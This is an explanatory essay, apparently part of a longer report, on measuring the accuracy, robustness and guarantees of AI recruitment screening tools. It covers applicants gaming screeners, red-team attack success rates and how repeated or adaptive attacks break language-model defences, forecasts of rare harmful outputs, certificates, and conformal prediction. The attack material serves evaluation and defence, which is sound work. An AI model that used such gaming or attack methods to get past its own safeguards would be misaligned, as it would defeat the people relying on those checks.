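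Rewriting a CV is cheaper than buying books, particularly when the screening tool runs on a general-purpose model, because an applicant can ask a similar model to tailor her CV to the advertisement. In the earlier example of 2,000 applications, the tool recommends 160 of the 200 suitable applicants and 120 of the 1,800 unsuitable ones. If a quarter of the rejected applicants in each group get through by rewording their CVs, the tool recommends 10 more suitable people and 420 more unsuitable ones. Its accuracy drops from 92% to 71.5%, and its precision from 57% to 24%.

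That calculation assumes that the rewriting hides the truth. A nurse who adds a licence she had forgotten to mention makes the tool more accurate, and one who earns a new licence becomes a better candidate. The original game leaves out this last possibility because people in it are judged on the data they started with. It is not yet known how much applicants' rewriting helps or harms a real screening tool, and finding out would require data from real applicants.

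The firm could keep its criteria secret, but Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. They instead design rules that anticipate the changes. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. For recruitment, this suggests giving more weight to facts that are hard to fake, such as a licence number the hospital can verify, than to a fluent description of teamwork.

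### What a provider can measure before release

A user trial can measure the tool alone, the person with the tool and the person without it. One trial in China, whose registry entry Syfrah (2025) reproduces, was designed to measure all three. It aimed to recruit 6,360 members of the public. Each participant read one of 48 short medical cases, guessed the cause and the urgency unaided, then answered again after using either the language model DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers also tested models alone and 33 physicians on the same cases. The search-engine group matters because people may improve just by thinking about a case twice. The trial excluded DeepSeek users who finished in under six minutes, but search-engine users only if they finished in under three. This rule is questionable because some of the quickest DeepSeek users may have been those who checked its answers least.

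The software firm could randomly assign recruiters to judge past applications with or without the tool, and compare both groups' decisions with a panel's. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in agreement with the panel from 85% to 90%, it would need about 680 independent decisions in each group, and more if each recruiter makes several, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. It could also pay volunteers to rewrite their CVs with a chatbot's help, and test the tool on both versions. That would give an early estimate of how much gaming reduces the tool's accuracy, though volunteers have less at stake than people who need a job.

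No trial before release can observe D(θ) itself, because those applications don't exist until the tool is in use. Nor can it observe the habits that recruiters form over a year. After release, the hospital could have its recruiters judge a random sample of new applications each month before they see the tool's recommendations. Agreement between the recruiters' judgments and the recommendations would show how well the tool handles the CVs people now write, without counting cases where a recruiter just followed the tool.

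## Can robustness to deliberate attack be stated as a number?

The software firm can measure how well its tool handles bad scans much as it measures accuracy. It collects a few hundred badly scanned CVs, and the share the tool gets wrong is a fair estimate of the share it will get wrong next month, provided the scanners stay the same. A dishonest applicant, unlike a scanner, deliberately looks for the wording that will do the most damage. Suppose one wording in a million makes the tool recommend anybody. The average failure rate is then one in a million, and a test on 2,000 random wordings has only a 0.2% chance of including the one that works. But an applicant who finds that wording gets through every time and can pass it on to friends.

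*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) criticises the AI Act's robustness provisions for stating goals without parameters, metrics or acceptable limits. It argues that a robustness claim has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances it should withstand. "Recall falls by less than two points when the CV is a phone photograph" specifies both, and a hospital could check it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns the Act's requirements into questions for a provider in the firm's position, including what numerical threshold counts as appropriate robustness. A law that covers both X-ray software and recruitment could hardly set one threshold for everything, so Tamponi and colleagues want standards for each field to supply the detail.

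The existing standards are more general than that. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, the technology behind language models. Part 1 is an overview of assessment methods. Part 2 covers formal methods, which CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes as a way to "prove robustness properties" for every input in a defined region. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which rely on samples. A December 2025 draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives the example of swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors and counting how often the output changes. The draft prescribes no minimum, so the organisation assessing the system sets and justifies a threshold beforehand, and calls the system robust if the failure rate is lower.

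ISO/IEC acknowledges that statistical methods give no guarantee, although they can explore more inputs than proofs. Its two-sentence clause on measuring robustness to deliberate attack recommends measuring the error rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation", a limit on how far the attacker may change the input. That works for images, but the draft doesn't explain how to set such a limit for a CV.

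### How many attempts does the attacker get?

Red teams attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. They often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that made the system misbehave. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on the attackers' goals, the conditions they work under and the definition of success. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the system stays the same. The definition of success alone can make a large difference. According to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, many automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless.

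The number of attempts matters at least as much. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 100, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A seller could truthfully advertise the same system as 99% resistant, based on one attempt, or 37% resistant, based on 100.

This calculation assumes that every request is equally easy to break. The table shows three invented systems, against each of which an attacker succeeds 1% of the time when trying each harmful request once.

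| How vulnerable the requests are | Broken after 1 attempt each | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request: 1% chance per attempt | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| One request in 10: 10% chance; the rest: none | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One request in 100: always breaks; the rest: never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Repeating requests helps an attacker most when every request is equally likely to succeed. When only a few requests are likely to succeed, they do so within the first few tries, and the attacker's success rate then levels off. A tester who tries each request once can't tell the three systems apart.

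An attacker who doesn't care which request succeeds can pick a new one at random after each failure. Every attempt then has a 1% chance on average, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63% for all three systems. An applicant is closer to this position, since she can reword her CV as often as she likes and needs only one version to work.

A system's settings can change how much an attacker's success rate rises with repeated attempts, even when the single-attempt rate barely changes. Chouldechova and colleagues attacked a model with 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, or levels of randomness. The average success rate on one attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts became much more varied. An attacker gains little from repeating a prompt at very low temperatures, where it tends to get the same answer each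 time, and more when the answers are more random.

The attacker's knowledge and access also affect what an attempt budget means. The hospital might accept only one application per person per vacancy, but an applicant who knows which language model the tool uses could test versions of her application on her own copy of the model and submit only the one that worked. A declared rate for one attempt by someone who knows nothing about the tool would not apply to her.

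### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testers often evaluate a defence against a fixed set of known attacks, which can make it look more robust than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences for language models. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers adapted to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

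Researchers working on image classifiers had learned years earlier that a defence must also be tested against attacks adapted to it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to such tests, calls resistance to attacks that ignore the defence "necessary but not sufficient". Existing attacks target earlier defences, so a new defence may stop them only because nobody has adapted them to it yet.

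If a red team breaks the screening tool in 5% of its attempts, a real attacker with the same access and number of attempts can copy the red team's method and should also succeed about 5% of the time. An attacker with a better method will succeed more often. Apart from sampling error and mistakes by the judge, the measured rate is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. It is not a lower bound on what most applicants will achieve, because they will probably do worse than a professional red team. The test doesn't establish a maximum, because it leaves out methods the red team didn't try, but a buyer who reads "5% attack success rate" is likely to take it as one.

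Developers can point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, and Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true. They see progress against the average attack but very little against the worst one, since most models still produce harmful output under some attack.

A failed attack is evidence of safety, but the strength of that evidence depends on the attacker. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely a red team is to succeed against an unsafe system and against an acceptable one. If the chances of success are 90% and 10%, a failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine, because failure is nine times as likely against an acceptable system. If they are 90% and 85%, a failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5. A fixed list of prompts gives much weaker evidence when harm is rare. If each prompt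 causes harm once in 1,000 times on an unsafe system and once in 2,000 on an acceptable one, it takes about 4,400 prompts without harm to match the evidence from the first red team's one failed campaign.

These percentages are illustrative. To measure them, someone would have to try the red team's methods on systems already known to be unsafe or acceptable, and for deliberate attacks that knowledge is missing. The calculation still shows why it would be useful for the hospital to ask the firm how often the same red team has broken other tools.

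### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer whose model will answer a million requests can rarely test that many beforehand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to estimate how bad the worst request in a much larger number will be. A request that fails to draw out a harmful answer on one try may succeed on another, so they measure the probability, p, that each test request succeeds on a given try. They base their estimate on only the ten highest values of p.

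Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests how those values should grow. Let p now be the probability exceeded by only one request in n. For large n, −ln(−ln p) should rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of n. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten requests with the highest probabilities and extend it to larger n.

Suppose that one request in 100 has a success rate of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a success rate of at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight line continues, −ln p falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, to 6.1 and then 4.1. The worst request in 10,000 is then forecast to succeed about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer who had seen no request succeed more often than once in 10,000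 tries would therefore expect one request in 100,000 to succeed about once in 60.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of several dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these and compared them with the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test requests. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

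Most of these forecasts were of the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed on more than half of its tries.

Jones and colleagues' largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the test. Relying on ten values makes a forecast sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test, and Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, object that such estimates carry no guarantee of being correct. Jones and colleagues also assume that requests in use come from the same population as those in the test, and they did not study attackers who adapt. Their method therefore seems better suited to accidents than to attacks.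 The firm might use it to estimate whether a fault that appeared in none of 2,000 ordinary applications will appear among 200,000. It would be less reliable once applicants start learning from one another's successes, because their new CVs would no longer resemble the tested ones.

### What a certificate proves

Putting an upper limit on an attacker's success requires proving that no attack of a given kind can work. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives such a proof for image classifiers, which an attacker can often fool with changes too small for people to notice. The method adds random noise to every pixel of many copies of an image. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label wins. Because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the change has little effect on which label wins.

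Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than R can alter the winner, where:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. If σ = 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog", then R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift each of 1,000 pixels by about 3% of the brightness range.

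The proof uses the most fragile classifier that still labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat". With two labels, this classifier has a flat boundary between cats and dogs. If the attacker moves the image a distance d straight towards the boundary, the share of copies labelled "cat" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R here. Any other classifier with the same vote keeps at least as large a share, so the result holds for a network of any size and an attacker of any skill.

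The certificate guarantees that the label will not change, but the label may be wrong. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. If the vote was too close, the method issued no certificate.

The method correctly labelled and certified 49% of 500 ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Protection against larger changes requires more noise, which also lowers accuracy when there is no attack, from 67% for the classifier used at the smaller radius to 44% for the one used at the larger. Still, the 49% is the kind of minimum a buyer would want. On similar images, an attacker whose changes stay within the 0.5 radius cannot push accuracy below 49%, apart from a sampling error of about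 four points.

### Certificates for language models

A small change to the pixels of a cat picture still leaves a picture of a cat, but the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a text has changed. Deleting "not" from "not licensed to practise" in a CV reverses the meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. The applicant also has no reason to stick to small changes, because she writes the whole document. For chatbots, Rando and colleagues add that developers want to prevent harmful answers to every possible input, so there is no original text to measure changes against. They recommend working on narrower problems with precise limits, although even the problem of small pixel changes remains largely unsolved.

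Some researchers certify robustness only to narrower kinds of change. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts smoothing to changes that preserve meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms. Such a certificate might cover a job applicant's switch from "managed" to "led", but not an added paragraph addressed to the model. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies models that take both pictures and text, but only against changes to the picture. It leaves text to future work that "will require new conceptual and algorithmic advances".

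Other certificates bound the average failure rate over a population of inputs. *Lumos* (2025) reports bounds for two small language models on ten harmful requests, each combined with 50 randomly chosen attacks. On average, the probability of a safe response was between 39% and 90% for Llama-3.2-3B and between 52% and 76% for Qwen3-4B. These bounds apply only to attacks chosen at random in the same way. *C-SafeGen* (2026) calculates an upper limit on a model's risk that holds with high probability. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a similar certificate for regulators, but it is valid only for a stated range of inputs, and an attacker can choose the worst inputs within that range or use inputs outside it.

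Nazeri and colleagues calculate lower and upper limits on the probability that a language model will answer a given prompt harmfully. A model builds an answer by adding one word or part of a word at a time, and it assigns a probability to each possible addition. Their program searches the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The sum is a proven lower limit, because any harmful answers the search missed could only raise the total. A buyer, however, wants proof that the model is no more dangerous than declared, which requires an upper limit, and Nazeri and colleagues still rely on random sampling for that. Both limits apply only to the exact prompt tested.

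## What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Every figure so far has come from running a finished system and counting its errors. In conformal prediction, the provider instead chooses an error rate first, say 10%, and the system widens, trims or withholds its answers to meet it. A weak model can meet the same target as a strong one, but its output will be much vaguer. A buyer therefore can't use the error rate to judge how good the model is, and has to ask how much useful output is left.

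### Setting the threshold

Suppose the screening tool sorts each application into one of four outcomes (interview, reserve list, another vacancy or rejection) and gives each outcome a probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple and widely used version of the method, split conformal prediction. For the tool, it would work like this:

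1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits badly with the model's prediction. Here, an outcome's score is 1 minus the probability the tool gives it.
2. Collect n calibration cases, which are cases with known answers that nobody used to build or tune the tool. Calculate the score of the right answer in each.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the chosen error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. That score is the threshold.
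4. For each new case, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. These answers make up the prediction set.

With 99 calibration applications and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the tool returns every outcome with a probability of at least 15%. For an applicant with 70% for interview, 20% for the reserve list, 6% for another vacancy and 4% for rejection, it returns "interview or reserve list". For an applicant with 96% for interview, it returns only "interview".

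The prediction set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. This property is called coverage, and its proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. If the score of the new case's right answer is ranked together with the 99 calibration scores, and no two scores are equal, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set contains the right answer exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens when its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of that is 90/100. In general it is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1).

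The proof does not depend on the quality of the model, so it works even for a language model whose inner workings nobody understands. A poor model gives right answers high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the prediction sets larger. Having too few calibration cases also makes the sets larger. If n is smaller than 1/α − 1, then k is larger than n, no threshold exists, and the tool has to return all four outcomes every time. A 90% guarantee therefore needs at least 9 calibration cases, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. Pieces Technologies advertised a rate of one severe error in 100,000 summaries, and a guarantee at that rate would need at least 99,999 checked summaries.

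The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the firm might have drawn, but the firm uses only one. If the cases are independent draws from one population, the coverage from a particular calibration set follows a Beta distribution, with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2) in this example. With 99 cases, the standard deviation is √(0.09/101), or about 3 percentage points, and about 6% of firms that followed the procedure correctly would end up with coverage below 85%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation drops to just under one percentage point.

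A cautious firm can choose a higher threshold. To be at least 95% confident that its own coverage is 90% or more, it would use the 95th smallest of 99 calibration scores as the threshold instead of the 90th. With 999 scores, it could use the 916th instead of the 900th, which enlarges the prediction sets much less.

### Withholding answers

If the tool can only recommend an interview or a rejection, a prediction set with both outcomes gives the recruiter no guidance, but it counts as correct because one of the two must be right. Suppose the tool returns both outcomes for half of all applications and its overall error rate is 10%. All the errors are then in the other half, where the tool gave a single recommendation, so 20% of those recommendations are wrong. A recruiter who saw "90% guaranteed" beside a single recommendation would be misled.

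The error rate among the answers a system gives is more useful to its users than the chance, over all questions, that it answers and is wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) therefore aims to control that error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) has the same aim, for a system that either gives one answer or withholds it.

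A low error rate among the remaining answers can require a system to withhold many others. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. Let μ be the error rate when the system answers everything, α the target error rate among its answers, and p the share of cases it answers. Wrong answers that it gives make up at most αp of all cases, and wrong answers that it withholds at most 1 − p. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to:

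1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

The screening tool disagrees with recruiters on 8% of the firm's test applications. To guarantee an error rate of 2% on the recommendations it issues, the firm would have to withhold at least 0.06/0.98, or 6.1%, of the tool's recommendations. At the employer where half the applications are unusual and the tool is wrong on 22.5% overall, the minimum is 20.9%. These minimums apply only if every withheld recommendation is wrong, so a real tool would have to withhold more.

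Kotte tested six open-weight models on eight datasets. On one set of factual questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so meeting a 10% error target would mean withholding at least 78% of answers. When the task was to copy details from a text into a fixed format, they were wrong 3% of the time and no answers had to be withheld to meet the target. At strict targets, the most sensitive of three statistical methods could certify only 80 of the 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. Stronger models would do better. A provider can calculate the minimum share of answers it would have to withhold from an ordinary accuracy test, before it builds anything, and may find that keeping its intended promise would leave customers with very few answers.

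### Removing doubtful claims

A tool that writes summaries can't list every acceptable summary, so Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, trim the text instead. A language model writes an answer and splits it into separate claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. In the version that worked best, the model answers the same question five more times, and a claim's score is the number of those answers that contain it.

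People then mark every claim in a set of calibration answers as correct or incorrect. For each answer, the researchers find the lowest threshold at and above which all the remaining claims are correct. They sort these thresholds and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, as before. The proof is also the same, except that it ranks whole answers. With probability at least 1 − α, a new answer contains no incorrect claims after the filter removes every claim that scores below the chosen threshold.

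For example, a summary might say "She qualified in Manila in 2015 and holds a German nursing licence", where the licence is invented. Manila might also appear in all five other summaries, the year in four and the licence in two. If the calibrated threshold is four, the filter removes the licence, and the hospital reads only that she qualified in Manila in 2015. If the threshold is five, the filter also removes the year, even though it is correct.

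Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. The share of answers without an incorrect claim rose from about 30% to 80% for short biographies, from 78% to 93% for NaturalQuestions, a set of real Google queries, and from 75% to 95% for MATH, a set of competition problems. The filter kept about half the claims in the biographies and about three quarters in NaturalQuestions. On MATH, it still kept about 90% of the claims when the share of answers without an incorrect claim had risen by about 15 points. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date of birth and three award nominations but kept his newspaper, books and teaching.

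These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models make fewer mistakes to begin with. The test was also small, with 50 marked answers for each task. The researchers repeatedly split these at random, using 25 to set the threshold and 25 to test it. Correctness varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine points.

The guarantee doesn't cover what is missing from an answer. The filter can only delete claims, and an empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claim. In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues checked, omissions outnumbered hallucinations nine to one. A conformal filter would remove some hallucinations but add omissions.

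### How useful are the filtered answers?

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this drawback in detail for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model receives reference texts along with the question. The screening tool writes its summaries in a similar way, using the application as the reference text. The researchers gave the models a suitable reference every time to keep search errors out of the results.

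The experiments used three datasets: biographies of 601 people with Wikipedia pages, MATH, and Natural Questions. For the last two, most experiments used samples of about 1,000 questions. The 13 open models came from four families (Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss) and had between 135 million and about 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, split the answers into claims and judged whether each claim was correct.

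The usual measure of success, empirical factuality, counts empty answers as correct. Chen and colleagues added four measures of what the reader still gets:

| Measure | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Non-empty rate | Share of answers that keep at least one claim |
| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Share of non-empty answers without a false claim |
| Sufficient correctness | Share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question |
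| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same share, among answers that had enough information before filtering |

Suppose a filter empties 50 of 100 summaries, and 40 of the other 50 contain no false claim. Empty summaries count as factual, so empirical factuality is 90% and the filter meets a 90% target. Non-vacuous factuality, which excludes the empty summaries, is 80%.

Chen and colleagues found that many answers were empty or too vague to be useful at high targets. All the scoring methods they compared kept few of the true claims at these levels. Some answers had already lacked the necessary information before filtering. This was especially common on MATH and Natural Questions, where conditional sufficient correctness was clearly higher than sufficient correctness.

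A larger scoring model did not reliably help. Within the Qwen3 family, the smallest model scored claims about as well as one more than 50 times its size. On the biographies, small models trained only to check whether a text supports a statement matched or beat general language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation. Scoring every claim is therefore practical for a provider, but using more computation to do it will not necessarily preserve more of the text.

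### When the calibration cases don't match

Chen and colleagues also deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption. They set thresholds for answers by small open models, once with 50 calibration examples from the same model and once with the 50 that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected from GPT-4. With the GPT-4 examples, factuality often fell below the target, especially at high targets and on MATH. Some of the small checking models seemed to withstand the mismatch when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but they kept very few true claims and did worse when another model wrote the answers.

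The screening firm's threshold therefore applies only to the complete configuration it was calibrated on. If the developer updates the language model without announcing it, the old calibration summaries come from a model the tool no longer uses. The firm would have to produce new summaries and have people mark them.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods, or "distractors". Factuality dropped sharply as the share of distractors grew, and on MATH it dropped quickly even at 10%. To prepare the filter, they then added distractors to the calibration answers too. When they added too few, factuality stayed below the target. The guarantee held again when the calibration and test answers had the same share of distractors, but a provider rarely knows that share in advance, and the threshold became so strict that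 far more answers were empty.

What counts as "correct" is also uncertain. On a sample of 200 claims, gpt-5-nano agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. The model was about as reliable as a person, but the proof assumes that the labels are true. A 95% guarantee therefore applies to one labeller's opinions, and another labeller might measure a quite different rate. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) makes a similar point about models that turn questions into database queries, where the certified error rate depends on which labels define a correct query.

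### Keeping more of the answer

Much of the work published in 2026 is on keeping more text at the same error rate, mainly through better scores. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines the judgements of several language models and keeps substantially more claims than earlier methods. *IntroConformal* (2026) uses signals from inside the model for answers about images, so the system withholds claims less often and the guarantee still holds.

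Filtering can still remove most of the correct claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the threshold to each question, which brings coverage on different topics closer to the target. With an 80% target and two small open models, both this method and the standard one removed roughly 80% to 90% of all claims, including more than 80% of the correct ones. About four or five claims per answer were left. This is far worse than GPT-4's result at the same target, probably because these models' confidence scores separated true claims from false ones poorly.

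Trimming is especially damaging when later steps depend on earlier ones, as in a calculation. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, apply the threshold while the model is still reasoning and stop the model when the risk of an error becomes too high. On school maths problems, filtering Llama 3.1 8B's finished solutions turned 70% of its right answers into wrong ones, while the new method did so for 16%. However, the new method kept only 25% to 35% of reasoning steps at a 90% target, and 14% to 22% at a 95% target.

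Wang and colleagues also offer the opposite guarantee, that the output keeps every correct step with a chosen probability, although some wrong ones may remain. At a 90% target, this version removed only 4% to 10% of the steps. A hospital that checks licences itself might prefer it, since a recruiter can look up a doubtful licence but may never learn of one that the filter deleted. The guarantee covers only what the model wrote, so it would not help if the model never mentioned the licence.

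### A sentence the firm could print

Suppose the firm collects 999 calibration applications, has reviewers mark every claim in the tool's summaries, and uses the stricter threshold, the 916th smallest. With invented test results, it could declare:

> "We are 95% confident that, for applications from the same population as our 999 calibration applications, at least 90% of this version's summaries contain no claim that our reviewers would mark as unsupported by the application. In a separate test, 3% of summaries were empty, and the others kept 70% of their supported claims."

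The second sentence is necessary because a tool that printed only blank pages would satisfy the first. "Unsupported by the application" is narrower than "false", so a summary that repeats an applicant's lie about a licence still counts as correct. The 90% is an average over all applications, so the rate for applicants with foreign qualifications could be much lower.

"This version" has to cover the language model, its instructions, the program that splits summaries into claims, and the scoring method. The firm must settle all of these before it looks at the calibration results. If it tried two models and kept the one that did better on the calibration cases, the guarantee would no longer hold, for reasons covered by an exercise in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook. The 95% confidence also requires independent cases, so the firm should draw each of its 999 cases from a different vacancy.

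If those vacancies were all office jobs, the declaration could be true without guaranteeing anything about the hospital's nursing applications. *CoFact* tries to extend the guarantee to changing inputs by reweighting the calibration cases. The hospital could also ask the firm to recalibrate the tool on the hospital's own past applications. With 200 applications and a 90% target, the standard deviation of the coverage would be about two percentage points, but reviewers would first have to check every claim in 200 summaries.

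## Can a guarantee hold for each kind of case, or after the inputs change?

A tool can meet a 90% guarantee overall and still fail more than half the applicants of one kind. Suppose nine tenths of applicants trained in Germany, and the tool's prediction sets contain the right outcome for 95% of them. For the remaining tenth, who trained abroad, the sets contain it 45% of the time. The overall rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

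Conformal prediction guarantees only how often prediction sets contain the right outcome overall, which is called marginal coverage. If X is the application, Y the right outcome and C(X) the prediction set, the guarantee is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α. An applicant would prefer conditional coverage, which requires P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every application x. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

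Language models have the same problem. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that a marginal guarantee can cover easy prompts more often than promised and hard prompts less often. When Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated a filter jointly on questions about inventions and landmarks, the standard method met its target overall but was not close to it on each topic separately.

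### Why no method can promise 90% for every applicant

Without assumptions about the data, conditional coverage is possible only with useless answers. Suppose the answer is a number, the inputs vary continuously (so no exact input has a positive probability), and the method has to work for every possible population. Then at almost every input, the interval it returns has an infinite expected length. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. Intuitively, as Lee and Ren (2025) explain in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, the calibration data almost surely don't include the exact input in question, so they provide no information about how much the answers vary there.

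*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the result from the classical theory of hypothesis tests. It treats a prediction set as the answers that a test fails to reject. Leaving out the right answer is then a false rejection, and a small set requires a test that is good at rejecting wrong answers. The paper's version of the result also covers tasks with a fixed list of answers. For a screening tool with four outcomes and a 90% guarantee, it implies that the set for any single application must contain at least 3.6 outcomes on average. A tool that ignored the application and returned all four outcomes 90% of the time, and none otherwise, would do equally well.

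The proof uses a second population, identical to the real one except that all four outcomes are equally likely for one application, x. Since x has zero probability, it never appears among the calibration cases, so both populations produce the same calibration data and the tool returns the same sets. In the second population, the chance that the set for x contains the right outcome is the set's average size divided by four. That chance must be at least 90%, so the average size must be at least 3.6 in both populations.

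Text is not strictly continuous, because each possible CV has some tiny probability, but this barely changes the result. If a particular CV appears once in a billion applications and the firm has 999 calibration cases, then by the same argument the minimum of 3.6 falls by about four millionths.

With added assumptions, a guarantee can hold for each kind of case. Textbook linear regression assumes a straight-line relation with bell-shaped errors of constant spread. If that is true, its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time at every input. But nobody has a comparably reliable formula for how recruiters' decisions depend on the text of a CV.

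### Every large group at once

Barber and colleagues next considered a weaker promise: 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A provider can achieve this by guaranteeing 99% coverage overall. Errors then make up at most 1% of all cases, and even if they all fall in one group with a tenth of the cases, that group's error rate is 10%. In general, an error rate of α in every group with a share of at least δ requires an overall error rate of αδ.

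Their main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better than this when the answer is a number and the inputs are continuous. If a forecast's errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations either side and a 99% interval extends 2.58, so moving from 90% to 99% would make the intervals 57% wider. The increase is this large because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think to name, such as whichever tenth of applicants the tool handles worst.

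A provider might settle for a guarantee that holds for groups of similar applicants. Whether that helps depends on how varied the groups can be. Barber and colleagues measure this by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases from which the family of groups can pick out every possible subset. Suppose a program turns each application into 384 numbers, and a group is every applicant whose numbers fall within some distance of a given point. This family has a VC dimension of 385. If the numbers behave like continuous ones, a provider with 191 or fewer calibration cases can do no better than with the 99% approach. To do nearly as well as if it knew the population, it would need about 700,000 cases for groups that make up at least a tenth of the population, even if the theorem's unspecified constant were as favourable as 1.

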